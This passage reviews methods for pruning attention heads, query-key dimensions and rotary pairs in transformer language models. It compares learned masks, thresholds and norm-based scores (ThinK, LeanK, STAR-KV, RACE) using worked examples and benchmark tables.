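The sigmoid maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the values cluster near 0 and 1. The gate $z$ multiplies the component. Because the formula stretches $s$ slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then clips it to that range, the gate is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, it is exactly 0 in 23% of draws and exactly 1 in another 23%. Raising $b$ to 3 makes it exactly 1 in 86% of draws.

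The penalty is $\lambda$ times the expected number of nonzero gates. That number changes smoothly with $b$, so gradient descent can minimise it. Louizos and colleagues call gates of this kind hard concrete gates.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put one such gate on each of the 48 attention heads in the encoder (the part that reads the source sentence) of an English-Russian translation model. Nearly all the gates ended up fully open or fully closed. Voita and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which discourages middle values. A half-open gate passes on a different amount at every step, so the rest of the model can't rely on it.

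With 10 heads left, the model stayed within 0.15 points of its original BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations. A model trained on film and television subtitles lost 0.25 points with 4 heads left. But Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder's weights along with the gates, so the remaining heads could learn to do what the deleted ones had done. The original encoder may therefore have used more heads than the retrained one needed.

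They also obtained models with different numbers of heads by changing the penalty weight $\lambda$. A fixed penalty for each open gate removes the shrinkage, but the number of components kept still depends on $\lambda$. When two components are duplicates, the penalty favors closing one of them, and which one closes is a matter of chance.

### Learning a threshold instead of a mask

Another approach is to learn a cutoff and let the size of each component decide whether it stays. Bhatnagar, Moradifirouzabadi and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-KV*, do this to shrink the KV cache. They apply singular value decomposition to the key and value weights, so their method selects singular directions, not single dimensions. It learns one threshold $t$ for the keys of each head and one for the values of each layer. During training, a singular value $\sigma$ becomes

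$$\tilde{\sigma} = \begin{cases} \sigma \tanh\big(s(\sigma - t)\big) & \text{if } \sigma \ge t \\ 0 & \text{if } \sigma < t \end{cases}$$

where $s$ now sets how sharp the cutoff is. With a threshold of 1 and a sharpness of 5, for example, a singular value of 1.1 shrinks to 0.51, but 1.5 becomes 1.48 and 2 stays at 2.00. The method's name includes "soft thresholding", but it leaves values well above the threshold almost unchanged.

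After training, Bhatnagar and colleagues delete every direction below the threshold and restore every direction above it to full size. This should be safer than LeanK's direct cutoff because the deleted directions were already at zero during training, so the compressed model had learned its thresholds without them.

STAR-KV's threshold determines only how many directions a head keeps, because the head always keeps those with the largest singular values. Ahmad and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small that large singular values did not guarantee importance, so STAR-KV's selections are weaker evidence about which directions a head uses. The number kept can also depend on how the weights are scaled. Doubling a head's key weights and halving its query weights leaves its attention scores unchanged but doubles the singular values that STAR-KV compares with the threshold.

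To push the thresholds up, STAR-KV adds a penalty of $\lambda \sum_i e^{-t_i}$ to the KL divergence between the original and compressed models' predictions. The pressure fades as a threshold rises. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *BELT*, a rival compression method, argue that this penalty makes the thresholds too similar. When training settles, the pressure on each threshold must balance $g_i$, the rate at which the KL divergence grows as that threshold rises:

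$$\lambda e^{-t_i} = g_i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t_i = \log \lambda - \log g_i$$

The logarithm compresses the differences between heads. If the divergence grows six times as fast for one head as for another, their thresholds differ by only 1.8.

The derivation is sound, but it doesn't support Liu and colleagues' claim that the thresholds are nearly identical. They report that the most extreme growth rate differs from the average by 50 to 72%, and they put the resulting limit on the gap between thresholds at about 0.1, but their formula gives a limit of 1.1 to 1.8. Whether that is small depends on the size of the singular values. They also acknowledge that heads with equal thresholds can keep different numbers of directions, because their singular values differ.

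In BELT, the user sets the number of directions to keep in the whole model instead of a penalty weight. Training distributes these directions among the heads, with at least one for each set of keys or values. This makes the amount of compression explicit, as in LeanK's second stage. During training, however, gates can be partly open, and two half-open gates count as one direction toward the total. BELT still has to turn them into whole directions at the end.

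### Checks on a set of scores

Chiang and Yogatama report scores for only one penalty weight, but measuring how much of a score comes from the penalty requires a sweep over several. In the simplified case, a dimension's score reaches 0 when $\lambda$ is twice the increase in loss from removing that dimension. The weight at which each score reaches 0 would therefore distinguish dimensions that all score close to 1, or all score 0, in a single run. The sweep would also show whether slow dimensions keep nonzero scores more often than fast ones at every penalty weight.

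Zhang and colleagues tried several penalty weights on Llama 3.1 8B, always removing 70% of the key dimensions. On RULER texts of 32,000 tokens, the unpruned model scored 86.0. The pruned versions scored 84.4 with a weight of 0.04, 85.8 with 0.06, 85.5 with 0.08 and 85.1 with 0.10. They conclude that LeanK is robust to this choice, which is fair for weights from 0.06 to 0.10. A weak penalty may do worse because too many multipliers stay close to 1, which makes it harder to pick out the top 30%.

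Bhatnagar and colleagues report that changing STAR-KV's penalty weight altered average accuracy on short tasks by at most 0.25%. Liu and colleagues got much worse results when they ran the method. In their tests, Llama 2 7B averaged 59.7% on six short tasks with half the cache removed, whereas Bhatnagar and colleagues report 64.3% on the same tasks with 60% removed. Differences in the penalty weight, the calibration texts or the code could account for this gap, so varying the penalty weight within one setup may understate how much the results depend on the setup.

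Testing a mask on a task not used in training shows whether it fits the model or only the training texts. Bhatnagar and colleagues learned their thresholds on educational web pages. With 60% of the cache removed, Llama 3.1 8B's average on nine RULER tasks fell from 96.9 to 89.0, and its score on one retrieval task with many similar labels fell from 99.8 to 86.0. Testing only on ordinary web text could have missed this loss. Chiang and Yogatama fitted and tested their masks on the same questions, so their scores carry the opposite risk.

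Changing the training task is a stricter test, but the penalty can affect the result. When Zhang and colleagues trained a LeanK mask on another method's retrieval task, they adjusted the training settings to suit that task. Accuracy was similar, so LeanK can work with either task, but the same penalty weight may not suit both. A task with larger errors would need a stronger penalty to produce the same scores.

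Repeating the training with different random seeds can expose duplicates if the seeds change the starting values or the training texts. Bhatnagar and colleagues ran a second seed for LongChat 7B and got an average of 88.7 on RULER, compared with 88.3 for the first. Chiang and Yogatama report no repeated runs.

Two masks can preserve the model's answers equally well while keeping different dimensions from each duplicate pair, so similar accuracy isn't enough to establish which dimensions the model uses. Researchers would need to compare the masks themselves. Two random masks that each keep 30% of the dimensions share about 30% of their choices. If masks from different seeds share little more than that, their scores are almost no evidence of which individual dimensions the model uses.

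## What do norms measure, and why can they mislead?

A norm measures the overall size of a list of numbers. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares. Computing a norm takes much less computation than learning a mask, which requires thousands of training steps, or doing a good ablation, which requires many runs of the model. Researchers use both norms to rank dimensions, expecting those with small norms to contribute little. But dimensions with large norms can also contribute little, as Zhang and colleagues found for some keys in Llama 3.1 8B.

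### Four measures of size

The simplest measure needs only the weights. The row norm of query dimension $c$ is

$$\|w_c\|_1 = \sum_n \big|W_Q[c,n]\big|$$

Computing the norm takes one pass over the weights and no text. Chiang and Yogatama used it for a quick look at their three models before training masks, but warned that it may not directly reflect a dimension's importance. Bayram calls the norm "utility", the word Chiang and Yogatama use for their mask scores.

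The absolute value of a query entry is at most the row norm times the largest absolute value in the token vector, but it can be much smaller. If a row has weights 3 and −3 and the token vector is (1, 1), the row norm is 6 but the query entry is 0. For the same token vector, a row with weights 1 and 1 has a row norm of only 2 but gives a query entry of 2.

Running the model on some text avoids this problem. Barbero and colleagues average the length of each rotary pair's query arrow over all $S$ tokens, and do the same for keys:

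$$\frac{1}{S} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \big\|q_i^{(p)}\big\|_2$$

The limit on a pair's contribution that justifies this measure is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

$$\big|q_i^{(p)} \cdot k_j^{(p)}\big| \le \big\|q_i^{(p)}\big\|\,\big\|k_j^{(p)}\big\|$$

The measure needs one forward pass and no gradients. Barbero and colleagues ran Gemma 7B on ten Shakespeare quotes and, for their overview, averaged each pair's length over the 16 heads in each layer. This average is 1 for a pair with length 16 in one head and 0 in the others, and also for a pair with length 1 in every head, so they also plotted the first layer's heads separately.

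An activation norm for queries still leaves out the keys, and the reverse. Xu, Jie and colleagues (2024), in *ThinK*, combine the two. They want to delete key dimensions while changing the table of scores between all queries and keys as little as possible. If $Q_c$ lists the values of dimension $c$ over the queries and $K_c$ lists its values over the keys, the dimension's score is

$$\big\|Q_c K_c^\top\big\|_F = \|Q_c\|_2\,\|K_c\|_2$$

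The left side is the L2 norm of every product between a query entry and a key entry. For a single dimension, it equals the product of two ordinary norms, so a program can compute it without building the full table of products. Xu and colleagues use all the keys in the prompt but only the last few queries, because these attend much like the later queries, when the model writes its answer.

ThinK treats dimensions separately, but their errors can interact. If $D$ is the set of deleted dimensions, the squared error in the table is

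$$\Big\|\sum_{c \in D} Q_c K_c^\top\Big\|_F^2 = \sum_{c \in D}\sum_{l \in D} (Q_c \cdot Q_l)(K_c \cdot K_l)$$

ThinK's scores include only the terms with $c = l$, so two dimensions with opposite contributions could both score highly even though deleting both would change nothing.

Tenison and colleagues rank whole rotary pairs, by pair energy:

$$E_p = \big\|Q^{(p)}\big\|_F^2 + \big\|K^{(p)}\big\|_F^2$$

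A pair's norm score is the sum of its squared query and key entries over a calibration text. Computing it on 32,768 tokens of educational web pages took 2.7 seconds and 6.1 gigabytes of memory. Scoring pairs by their query-key products took 11.6 seconds and 10.6 gigabytes, and scoring them from gradients took 8.3 seconds and 9.2 gigabytes. Calibrating on text from the same dataset as the test improved results modestly, by up to 5.4%.

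### What the bound guarantees

Tenison and colleagues justify pair energy with Proposition 1. If $D$ is now the set of deleted pairs, and tildes mark queries and keys after rotation, then

$$\Big\|\sum_{p \in D} \tilde{Q}^{(p)} \tilde{K}^{(p)\top}\Big\|_F \;\le\; \sum_{p \in D} \big\|Q^{(p)}\big\|_F \big\|K^{(p)}\big\|_F \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{p \in D} E_p$$

The left side is the total error in the scores, again before the division by $\sqrt{d}$. For a given number of deleted pairs, deleting those with the least energy minimizes the right side but, as Tenison and colleagues say, does not necessarily minimize the left side.

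The gap between the two can be large. The sum of products in the middle exceeds the real error when the deleted pairs' contributions cancel or when queries and keys point in different directions. Half the energy exceeds the product when queries and keys have different norms. If a query has norm 10 and its key has norm 1, the product is 10, but half the energy is 50.5.

Tenison and colleagues also extend the bound to the head's output, using the fact that attention weights change by at most half as much as the scores. But the total energy grows with the length of the text, so the bound soon becomes too loose to guarantee anything. For example, if a 128-dimensional head loses one pair whose query and key arrows all have length 1, even the tightest version of this bound exceeds the largest possible total change in the attention weights for texts of more than 1,024 tokens. The bound gives a reason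 to rank pairs by energy, but it doesn't show how many pairs a head can lose.

If a pair's product never changes any score by more than 0.05 after the division by $\sqrt{d}$, deleting the pair changes each attention weight by at most about 10% of its value. This guarantee requires every product to be small, not just the average. A key dimension that is 50 on one token and 0 on 999 others has an average size of only 0.05, but that one token may contain the fact the model must retrieve.

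### Scale can move between queries and keys

In a RoPE model without query-key normalisation, dividing a pair's queries by some factor and multiplying its keys by the same factor leaves every score unchanged. The next table compares two pairs and shows the effect of dividing pair A's query norm by five and multiplying its key norm by five.

| | Query norm | Key norm | Product | Pair energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
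| Pair A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 101 |
| Pair A, rescaled | 2 | 5 | 10 | 29 |
| Pair B | 5 | 5 | 25 | 50 |

Pair A has the larger query norm before rescaling and the smaller one after. Its rank by pair energy also changes, so RACE could keep a different pair in each of two models that compute the same function. Of these measures, only the product of the query and key norms ranks the pairs the same way in both models.

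Row norms have the same weakness. One could rescale Llama 3.1's weights so that its query row norms fall from fast to slow pairs instead of rising, without changing its predictions. Chiang and Yogatama's plot of row norms is therefore weak evidence on its own, but their ablations don't depend on this scaling.

Training may prevent extreme imbalances between query and key norms. Many models are trained with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and so favours small squared weights. For a fixed product, the sum of two squares is lowest when both numbers are equal. Weight decay could therefore make query norms a rough guide to the product, but nothing forces the two norms to be equal.

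With grouped-query attention, comparing query norms for the same pair is sound between heads in the same group, because rescaling the shared key pair changes all their matching query norms by the same factor. If one head in the group has three times the query norm of another for pair 20, rescaling leaves that ratio unchanged.

### Keys that are the same for every token

A dimension can add the same large amount to every score and have no effect, because the softmax ignores constant shifts. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states this invariance as a theorem. The dimension's effect depends on how much its key entry varies between tokens.

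The next table shows three dimensions of a head without RoPE that compares one query with two tokens. The table leaves out the division by $\sqrt{d}$. The last column gives the ratio of the two attention weights if no other dimension distinguishes the tokens.

| Query entry | Key entries | ThinK score | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 5 | 70.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 and −2 | 2.8 | 55 |
| 1 | 7 and 3 | 7.6 | 55 |

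The first dimension has by far the highest score, yet deleting it would change nothing. The other two have the same effect on attention, because the key entries differ by 4 in both. ThinK's score and pair energy have this problem because they measure error in the scores before the softmax, where a constant shift counts as a large error.

Large keys that barely vary may well occur in real models. Xu and colleagues plotted the sizes of keys in a Llama model and found that in layer 14, dimensions around the 50th were much larger than the rest on all tokens. Their plot shows absolute values, so a key entry that is always 5 looks the same as one that alternates between 5 and −5. The first would be useless in a head without RoPE, while the second could determine where the head attends.

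A key bias is the simplest source of such a component. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) shows that this bias adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, so the softmax cancels it. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) likewise concludes that one can always remove it without consequence. Keys can also have a constant part without a bias if the token vectors share a component.

These derivations assume a head without RoPE. With RoPE, the contribution of a constant key varies with distance.

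Suppose every token has the same key arrow of length 5, and a query arrow of length 10 points the same way before rotation. At distance 0, the pair adds 50 to the score before the division by $\sqrt{d}$. In the slowest pair of a 128-dimensional head with base 500,000, it adds 49.997 at a distance of 4,096 tokens. The contribution is nearly the same for every token in that range, so the softmax cancels it almost completely. With base 10,000, it adds 44.5 at that distance, which leaves a mild preference for nearby tokens. In the fastest pair, the contribution falls to −49.5 at a distance of three tokens. Arrows of the same lengths can therefore have almost no effect on attention in a very slow pair but determine where the head attends in a fast one.

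In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found the largest norms mostly in slow pairs. They suspect these pairs carry information about meaning. Slow pairs suit that purpose if keys differ between tokens, but the norms could be just as large if the keys were all alike.

Subtracting the average rotated key from every rotated key would correct for constant components. This shifts all of a query's scores equally, so it doesn't change the attention weights. In a pair that rotates very slowly, the subtraction removes nearly all of a constant key. In a fast pair, the rotated copies of that key point in every direction and average to almost nothing, so the norm stays large. That is correct because the key's contribution to the scores varies with position.

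### Arrows at right angles and tokens that don't matter

Two long arrows contribute little when they are almost at right angles. In a very slow pair, that angle stays much the same at any distance, so the norms overstate the pair's influence throughout the text. In a fast pair, the arrows don't stay at right angles. The fastest pair turns by 2 radians over two tokens, so arrows of length 10 and 5 that started at right angles then contribute about 45 or −45, before the division by $\sqrt{d}$.

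*Retrieval and competition* (2026) examines a head that attends to the start-of-sequence marker in a model trained on proteins. It compares the head's queries at position 0 with those inside the protein. At each frequency, it splits the difference in score into the parts due to changes in the query's length and in its angle to the marker's key. Both contribute, so norms alone would not fully explain why the head attends as it does.

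Norms also count tokens that receive almost no attention as much as any others. Suppose one token scores 20 and another scores 0, and one dimension contributes 5 to the second token's score. Deleting that dimension lowers the score to −5, but the token's attention weight was already only about two billionths. If both tokens had scored 0, the same deletion would have reduced the second token's weight from 0.5 to 0.007. ThinK's score and pair energy would count the dimension equally in both cases.

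### What row norms omit in Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2

A row norm depends only on the weights in one matrix, but other parts of the model can also affect the size of a query. For example, many models apply learned gains just before attention. Folding these gains into the query matrix changes the row norms without changing any query.

Standard descriptions of Qwen2.5 also include biases on its queries and keys. A query entry is then

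$$q_i[c] = w_c \cdot x_i + b_c$$

and the row norm ignores $b_c$. If the weights in a row were all zero and the bias were 10, the row norm would be 0 while the query entry was 10 on every token. Unlike a constant key, a constant query can matter even without RoPE, because it multiplies a different key entry for each token and so gives some tokens higher scores than others. Activation norms do include biases. That makes them more complete for queries, but for keys in very slow pairs it can inflate the norm with a constant that the softmax nearly cancels.

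Descriptions of OLMo 2 include query-key normalisation. With the root-mean-square size written as rms and the learned gain as $g_c$, a query entry becomes

$$q_i'[c] = g_c\, \frac{w_c \cdot x_i}{\text{rms}(W_Q x_i)}$$

Doubling the whole query matrix doubles every row norm but leaves $q_i'$ the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that models add to avoid dividing by zero. The gains can also reverse the order of two rows. If the rows produce typical entries of 4 and 1, and their gains are 0.5 and 4, the entries after the gains are in the ratio 2 to 4.

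These omissions might help explain an odd result from Bayram, who compared the average row norms of retrieval heads and other heads in four models. The difference $d$ is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread among heads, so a positive value means that retrieval heads have larger row norms. To get the $p$-values, Bayram shuffled the labels within each layer 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled labels gave a gap as large as the real one.

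| Model | $d$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.49 | 0.0003 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.50 | 0.0001 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Retrieval heads have smaller row norms than other heads in Qwen2.5 but larger ones in OLMo 2, and this held when Bayram used the stricter detector. The gap in Llama 2 is nearly as large as in OLMo 2, but shuffling within layers shows that it could easily come from differences between layers. RoPE's base doesn't explain the pattern, because OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 have the same base.

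It's possible that Qwen2.5's retrieval heads get more of their query size from biases, or that OLMo 2's gains offset the larger row norms in its retrieval heads. The two Llama models fit this conjecture, since they have neither component and show no significant difference. But the models also differ in training data and tokenizers, and four models are too few to separate these causes. One could test the idea by measuring queries after the bias or normalisation is applied and checking whether the opposite signs remain.

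Normalisation also makes Bayram's results from OLMo 2's training harder to interpret. Across 45 saved versions of the model, the average row norm fell as the number of retrieval heads rose, with a correlation of −0.75. Weight decay could shrink the query matrix while normalisation kept the queries at the same size, so the falling row norms may have nothing to do with retrieval. Bayram reports the association without claiming that either change caused the other.

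Chiang and Yogatama found an exception in Qwen2.5, whose retrieval heads don't tend to have lower mask scores in their fast dimensions. Missing biases can't explain this exception, because the mask scores were learned by running the heads on text, and the masked queries already included any bias.

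## How have norms fared against masks and ablations?

Norms have predicted fairly well which dimensions a model can lose under moderate pruning, but poorly under heavy pruning on tasks that require exact recall. Three sets of experiments, each using a different norm, support this. Zhang and colleagues compared norms of query-key products with LeanK's learned mask. Bayram used row norms to choose dimensions for ablation, and Tenison and colleagues compared pair energy with other ways of choosing rotary pairs.

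### Large norms with little effect

Zhang and colleagues removed key dimensions from Llama 3.1 8B in groups of four. After each removal, they ran a RULER task in which the model must find one label among many similar ones in a text of 64,000 tokens. Removing some groups with large norms barely changed the score.

Their norm is ThinK's score for a dimension, divided by the size of the head's whole table of scores:

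$$r_c = \frac{\|Q_c K_c^\top\|}{\|Q K^\top\|}$$

The queries come from the last part of the text and the keys from all of it. A key dimension that is large but nearly the same on every token would have a high $r_c$ but little effect, because the softmax cancels shifts shared by all the scores. Redundancy is another possible explanation, because the experiment removed only one group at a time.

### Norm masks at 60% and 70%

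To test norms as a pruning method, Zhang and colleagues averaged $r_c$ over 100 texts from the same task and built one fixed mask from the averages. With 60% of the key dimensions removed, Llama scored 81.6 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, against 84.4 without pruning. ThinK, which measures the norms separately for each text, scored 80.6. The fixed mask's lead came entirely from the variable-tracking task, where it scored 91.5 and ThinK scored 72.0. ThinK averaged about half a point higher on the other 12 tasks.

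At 70%, both norm methods did much worse on Llama:

| Text length in tokens | Llama, unpruned | Fixed norm mask | ThinK | Qwen, unpruned | ThinK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.1 | 68.7 | 58.3 | 94.1 | 86.7 |
| 8,000 | 93.1 | 57.5 | 39.2 | 91.7 | 80.6 |
| 16,000 | 90.2 | 54.8 | 37.5 | 90.8 | 80.5 |
| 32,000 | 86.0 | 55.9 | 36.4 | 89.1 | 81.7 |
| 64,000 | 84.4 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 80.7 | 67.1 |
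| 128,000 | 73.5 | 55.5 | 40.0 | 63.6 | 60.4 |
| Average | 87.1 | 57.7 | 41.1 | 85.0 | 76.2 |

LeanK's learned mask averaged 86.8 on Llama with the same share removed. Raising the pruning level from 60% to 70% lowered the fixed norm mask's score by 27.6 points at 64,000 tokens, so a norm mask that looks adequate at one pruning level can fail at the next.

ThinK did much better on Qwen2.5 7B than on Llama. Zhang and colleagues report that its average score on Qwen fell 26% to 62.8, but their six individual scores average 76.2, a drop of about 10%.

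They also tried the selection rule from Double Sparsity, a method that uses dimensions with large query-key norms to locate important tokens. At 64,000 tokens, Llama scored 29.9 with 60% of key dimensions removed and 14.0 with 70% removed. The fixed mask described above is also based on query-key norms, but it scored 81.6 at 60%, more than 50 points higher. Double Sparsity's rule was not meant for deleting dimensions. It also measures norms on separate chunks of text, which ignores the special role of the first and most recent tokens.

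### Most of the gap came from the budget for each head

ThinK removes the same share of dimensions from every head, while LeanK learns how many each head should keep. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by giving each head the number of dimensions that LeanK had chosen for it, then letting ThinK's norms decide which ones to keep. The scores are for Llama on RULER at 64,000 tokens, with 70% removed:

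| Number kept in each head | Choice within the head | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Norms (ThinK) | 35.3 |
| Learned | Norms | 76.6 |
| Learned | Learned mask (LeanK) | 84.1 |
| All | None needed | 84.4 |

The learned budget accounts for about 41 of the 49 points separating ThinK from LeanK. Within each head, choosing dimensions by norm worked reasonably well. More than half of the remaining gap came from variable tracking, where selection by norm scored 39.6 and the learned mask scored 94.3. Both scored 100 on the two easiest needle tests.

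Norms look better in this result than in the headline comparison, but norms alone would not have reached 76.6, because the budget came from the learned mask. The budget also makes the ranking by norm matter less, since every ranking gives the same result in a head that keeps no dimensions.

It's unclear whether the fixed norm mask could also shift its budget between heads. Zhang and colleagues combined the ratios from all heads into one list to measure how stable they were, but they don't say whether they then built the mask by ranking that whole list or by taking an equal share from each head. Ranking the whole list might not have helped much anyway, because $r_c$ compares a dimension with the rest of its own head and so can't identify unneeded heads, such as those that LeanK emptied.

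The budget experiment covered only Llama. ThinK may have done better on Qwen because equal budgets suit that model, but these results don't show whether that is the reason.

### Row norms in retrieval heads

Bayram tested a simpler measure, the row norm of the query weights. If large row norms marked the important dimensions, zeroing the highest-norm ones should hurt recall more than zeroing the lowest-norm ones. In OLMo 2 7B's 30 strongest retrieval heads, it didn't:

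| 16 dimensions zeroed in each head | Recall |
|---|---|
| Highest row norm | 1.00 |
| Lowest row norm | 0.985 |
| Random | 1.00 |
| Slowest | 0.885 |

Deleting the lowest-norm dimensions caused three failures in 200 texts, while deleting the highest-norm ones caused none. If the two deletions were equally harmful, a three-to-none split would still occur about a quarter of the time, so the difference is no evidence that low-norm dimensions matter more. In Qwen2.5 7B, recall also stayed near its maximum without the highest-norm dimensions, while zeroing the slowest dimensions did far more damage.

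Bayram concludes that retrieval depends on a dimension's frequency and not on its norm. The claim about frequency has good support, but the claim about norm rests on a null result with only one number of dimensions. Bayram varied that number only for the slowest dimensions and for random ones.

Sixteen is a small number of dimensions to remove from OLMo. Removing the 8 slowest left recall at 0.985, so even if half of the 16 highest-norm dimensions were among the slowest, removing all 16 might have had almost no effect on recall. Bayram doesn't report how much the two rankings overlap. Removing 64 random dimensions reduced recall to 0.375, so it would be much more informative to remove 32, 48 and 64 dimensions in order of norm.

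Rotary pairs make the comparison uneven too. The 16 slowest dimensions form 8 complete pairs, so zeroing them removes everything those pairs contribute. Ranking by row norm treats each dimension separately, so it can remove one member of a pair and leave the other. In a slow pair, which barely rotates, the remaining member still contributes nearly what it did before. A random set of 16 also splits pairs, since it contains only about one complete pair on average. Comparing high norms with random choice is therefore fairer than comparing high norms with low frequencies. Ranking pairs by their combined norm would fix this.

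The null result also applies only to row norms. Row norms leave out OLMo 2's query normalisation and gains, so activation norms might have done better. The result is not evidence against Chiang and Yogatama's mask scores either.

### Do retrieval heads have larger norms?

Bayram compared whole heads and found that retrieval heads had smaller row norms than other heads in Qwen2.5 7B ($d = -0.49$) but larger ones in OLMo 2 7B ($d = 0.50$). The similar gap in Llama 2 7B had a $p$-value of 0.000007 in an ordinary t-test but 0.43 in the layer-clustered test, which shuffles labels only within layers.

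The t-test treats 1,024 heads as independent observations, but heads in the same layer share inputs and tend to have similar norms. Suppose a model's early layers contain 100 heads with a row norm of 10, and its late layers contain 100 heads with a row norm of 6. If 40 early heads and 10 late heads are retrieval heads, the retrieval heads average 9.2 and the others 7.6, even though each retrieval head has the same norm as the other heads in its layer.

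Shuffling the "retrieval" labels among all 200 heads would almost never produce a gap that large, so the difference would look highly significant. The layer-clustered test keeps the number of retrieval heads in each layer fixed, so in this example every shuffle gives the same gap as the real labels, and the $p$-value is 1. It therefore tests whether retrieval heads differ from other heads in their own layer.

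Bayram treats Llama 3.1 8B as another null result, with $d = 0.07$ and a $p$-value of 0.9998, but a $p$-value so close to 1 is suspicious. If the test ignores the sign of the gap, nearly every shuffle gave a larger gap than the real labels, with all three random seeds. That would be very unlikely if retrieval heads had the same norms as other heads in the same layer. More likely, their norms are smaller, and differences between layers hide this in the overall average. The correlation Bayram computed after removing differences between layers is consistent with this, at −0.15 in Llama 3.1, compared with −0.21 in Qwen and 0.18 in OLMo.

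If this reading is right, Llama 3.1 resembles Qwen even though it has no query biases, which would weaken the idea that those biases explain Qwen's result.

The opposite signs in Qwen and OLMo are better supported, because they held across three seeds, a range of detection thresholds, and the stricter detector. OLMo's result also held at 16-bit precision, where $d$ was 0.63.

Row norms are a weak guide to which heads do retrieval. If norms follow a bell curve, the $d$ of 0.50 in OLMo means that a random retrieval head has a larger norm than a random other head about 64% of the time. In Qwen, this happens about 36% of the time. Deleting the heads with the smallest norms would therefore tend to spare retrieval heads in OLMo and remove them in Qwen. The norms are also averaged over all 128 query dimensions of a head, so they don't show which of those dimensions matter.

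Weight size doesn't explain every ablation result for whole heads either. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) reports that one head of Gemma 4 31B ranked fourth of the 32 in its layer in ablations on a robotics task, and that correcting for the norm of its output weights didn't change its rank.

### Norms combined with frequency

One norm-based score did predict the effect of ablating heads. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a head's score table comes from its faster half of dimensions:

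$$w_{\text{hf}} = \frac{\|q_{\text{fast}} K_{\text{fast}}^\top\|}{\|q K^\top\|}$$

They computed it for every head in Llama 3.1 8B from a single text. Then they turned some heads into streaming heads, which can attend only to the first and most recent tokens, and tested the model on RULER at 64,000 tokens.

| Heads converted | RULER score |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4 |
| 25% with the highest $w_{\text{hf}}$ | 84.2 |
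| 50% with the highest $w_{\text{hf}}$ | 83.6 |
| 25% at random, average of four trials | 77.6 |
| 25% with the lowest $w_{\text{hf}}$ | 14.6 |

DuoAttention, which chooses heads by training, scored 84.0 with 50% of heads converted. A norm computed from one text therefore did nearly as well as a trained selection. The random control makes this strong evidence, at least for one model and benchmark.

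Unlike a plain norm, this score compares the fast dimensions with the whole head, so a head can have large norms overall and still get a low $w_{\text{hf}}$. The experiment stops heads from attending to distant tokens and leaves their dimensions intact, so it supports using norms to find heads that need long-range attention, but not to choose dimensions within those heads.

### Pair energy against other criteria

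The best results for choosing dimensions by norm come from RACE. Tenison and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing rotary pairs in Llama 3.2 3B, always keeping complete pairs. The uncompressed model has a perplexity of 13.40 on WikiText.

| Criterion | 87.5% of cache kept | 75% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair energy | 13.88 | 14.95 | 16.02 |
| Magnitude | 14.58 | 15.64 | 18.73 |
| Attention product | 14.13 | 14.87 | 17.86 |
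| Gradient-based Fisher score | 14.58 | 14.76 | 17.80 |
| Energy of queries only | 14.02 | 16.78 | 21.01 |
| Energy of keys only | 14.03 | 16.17 | 20.32 |
| Random | 14.95 | 17.74 | 26.09 |

Pair energy has the lowest perplexity at 87.5% and 50%. At 75%, the Fisher score and the attention product have slightly lower perplexity, although Tenison and colleagues say pair energy does best at every level. Their main results give pair energy a perplexity of 14.52 at 75%, which would put it first. The two figures for pair energy differ by more than the gap between the top three criteria, so the 75% results don't show which criterion is best.

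Most of these alternatives are norms too, since magnitude and attention product also measure the size of activations or of their products. Only the Fisher score uses the model's predictions, so the table mainly shows that one norm works better than others. Its clearest result in favour of norms is at 50%, where pair energy beats the Fisher score's estimate of how much each deletion would harm predictions (16.02 against 17.80). However, Fisher scores describe small changes, and removing half of the pairs at once is a large one. The comparison included neither a learned mask nor a ranking based on actual ablations.

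Comparisons with RAP, which ranks pairs by Fisher scores, gave similar results, with the norm-based RACE ahead under heavier compression. Tenison and colleagues retrained both methods' models in the same way. When they halved the query and key dimensions and left values intact, RACE had a perplexity of 14.78 on Llama, compared with 15.23 for RAP. On Granite 4.1 3B, RACE had 13.04 and RAP 13.96. When they removed only a quarter of Granite's query and key dimensions, RAP was slightly ahead, with 11.93 against 12.09.

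Selecting dimensions by both queries and keys also helped. Tenison and colleagues measured the error in the table of query-key products, relative to the size of the original table. It averaged 0.1051 with joint selection, 0.1120 with keys only and 0.1159 with queries only. This fits the argument that a query-key product depends on the sizes of both vectors. Joint selection reduced the error by only 6% relative to keys alone, but at 50% it reduced perplexity from 20.32 to 16.02. Error in the products before the softmax is evidently a poor predictor of how much damage a deletion does.

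Rankings by perplexity and by task accuracy also differ. At 50%, magnitude had a lower perplexity than query-only or key-only energy, but its average accuracy on nine short tasks was 0.45, compared with 0.52 for each of the other two. Pair energy had the lowest perplexity and the highest accuracy, 0.54.

### What retraining changes

The pair-energy scores also benefit from retraining. After compressing a model, Tenison and colleagues trained its attention weights for 250 steps on about a million tokens to match the original's predictions. Their main results all include this retraining. Their comparison of criteria seems to include it too, because its pair-energy figures at 87.5% and 50% equal those in the main results.

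A good score in that comparison therefore means the chosen pairs were a good starting point for retraining. The original model may have relied on other pairs, which retraining could have adapted the remaining pairs to replace. With 87.5% of the cache kept, even random pairs reached a perplexity of 14.95 after retraining, only about 1 higher than pairs chosen by pair energy.

Retraining made little difference when Tenison and colleagues kept 75% or more of the cache, so the results at 87.5% are decent evidence about the original weights. It made a large difference at 50%, where pair energy also had its biggest lead. RACE and RAP are the only criteria they show before retraining, so it's unclear how much of that lead existed before the weights changed.

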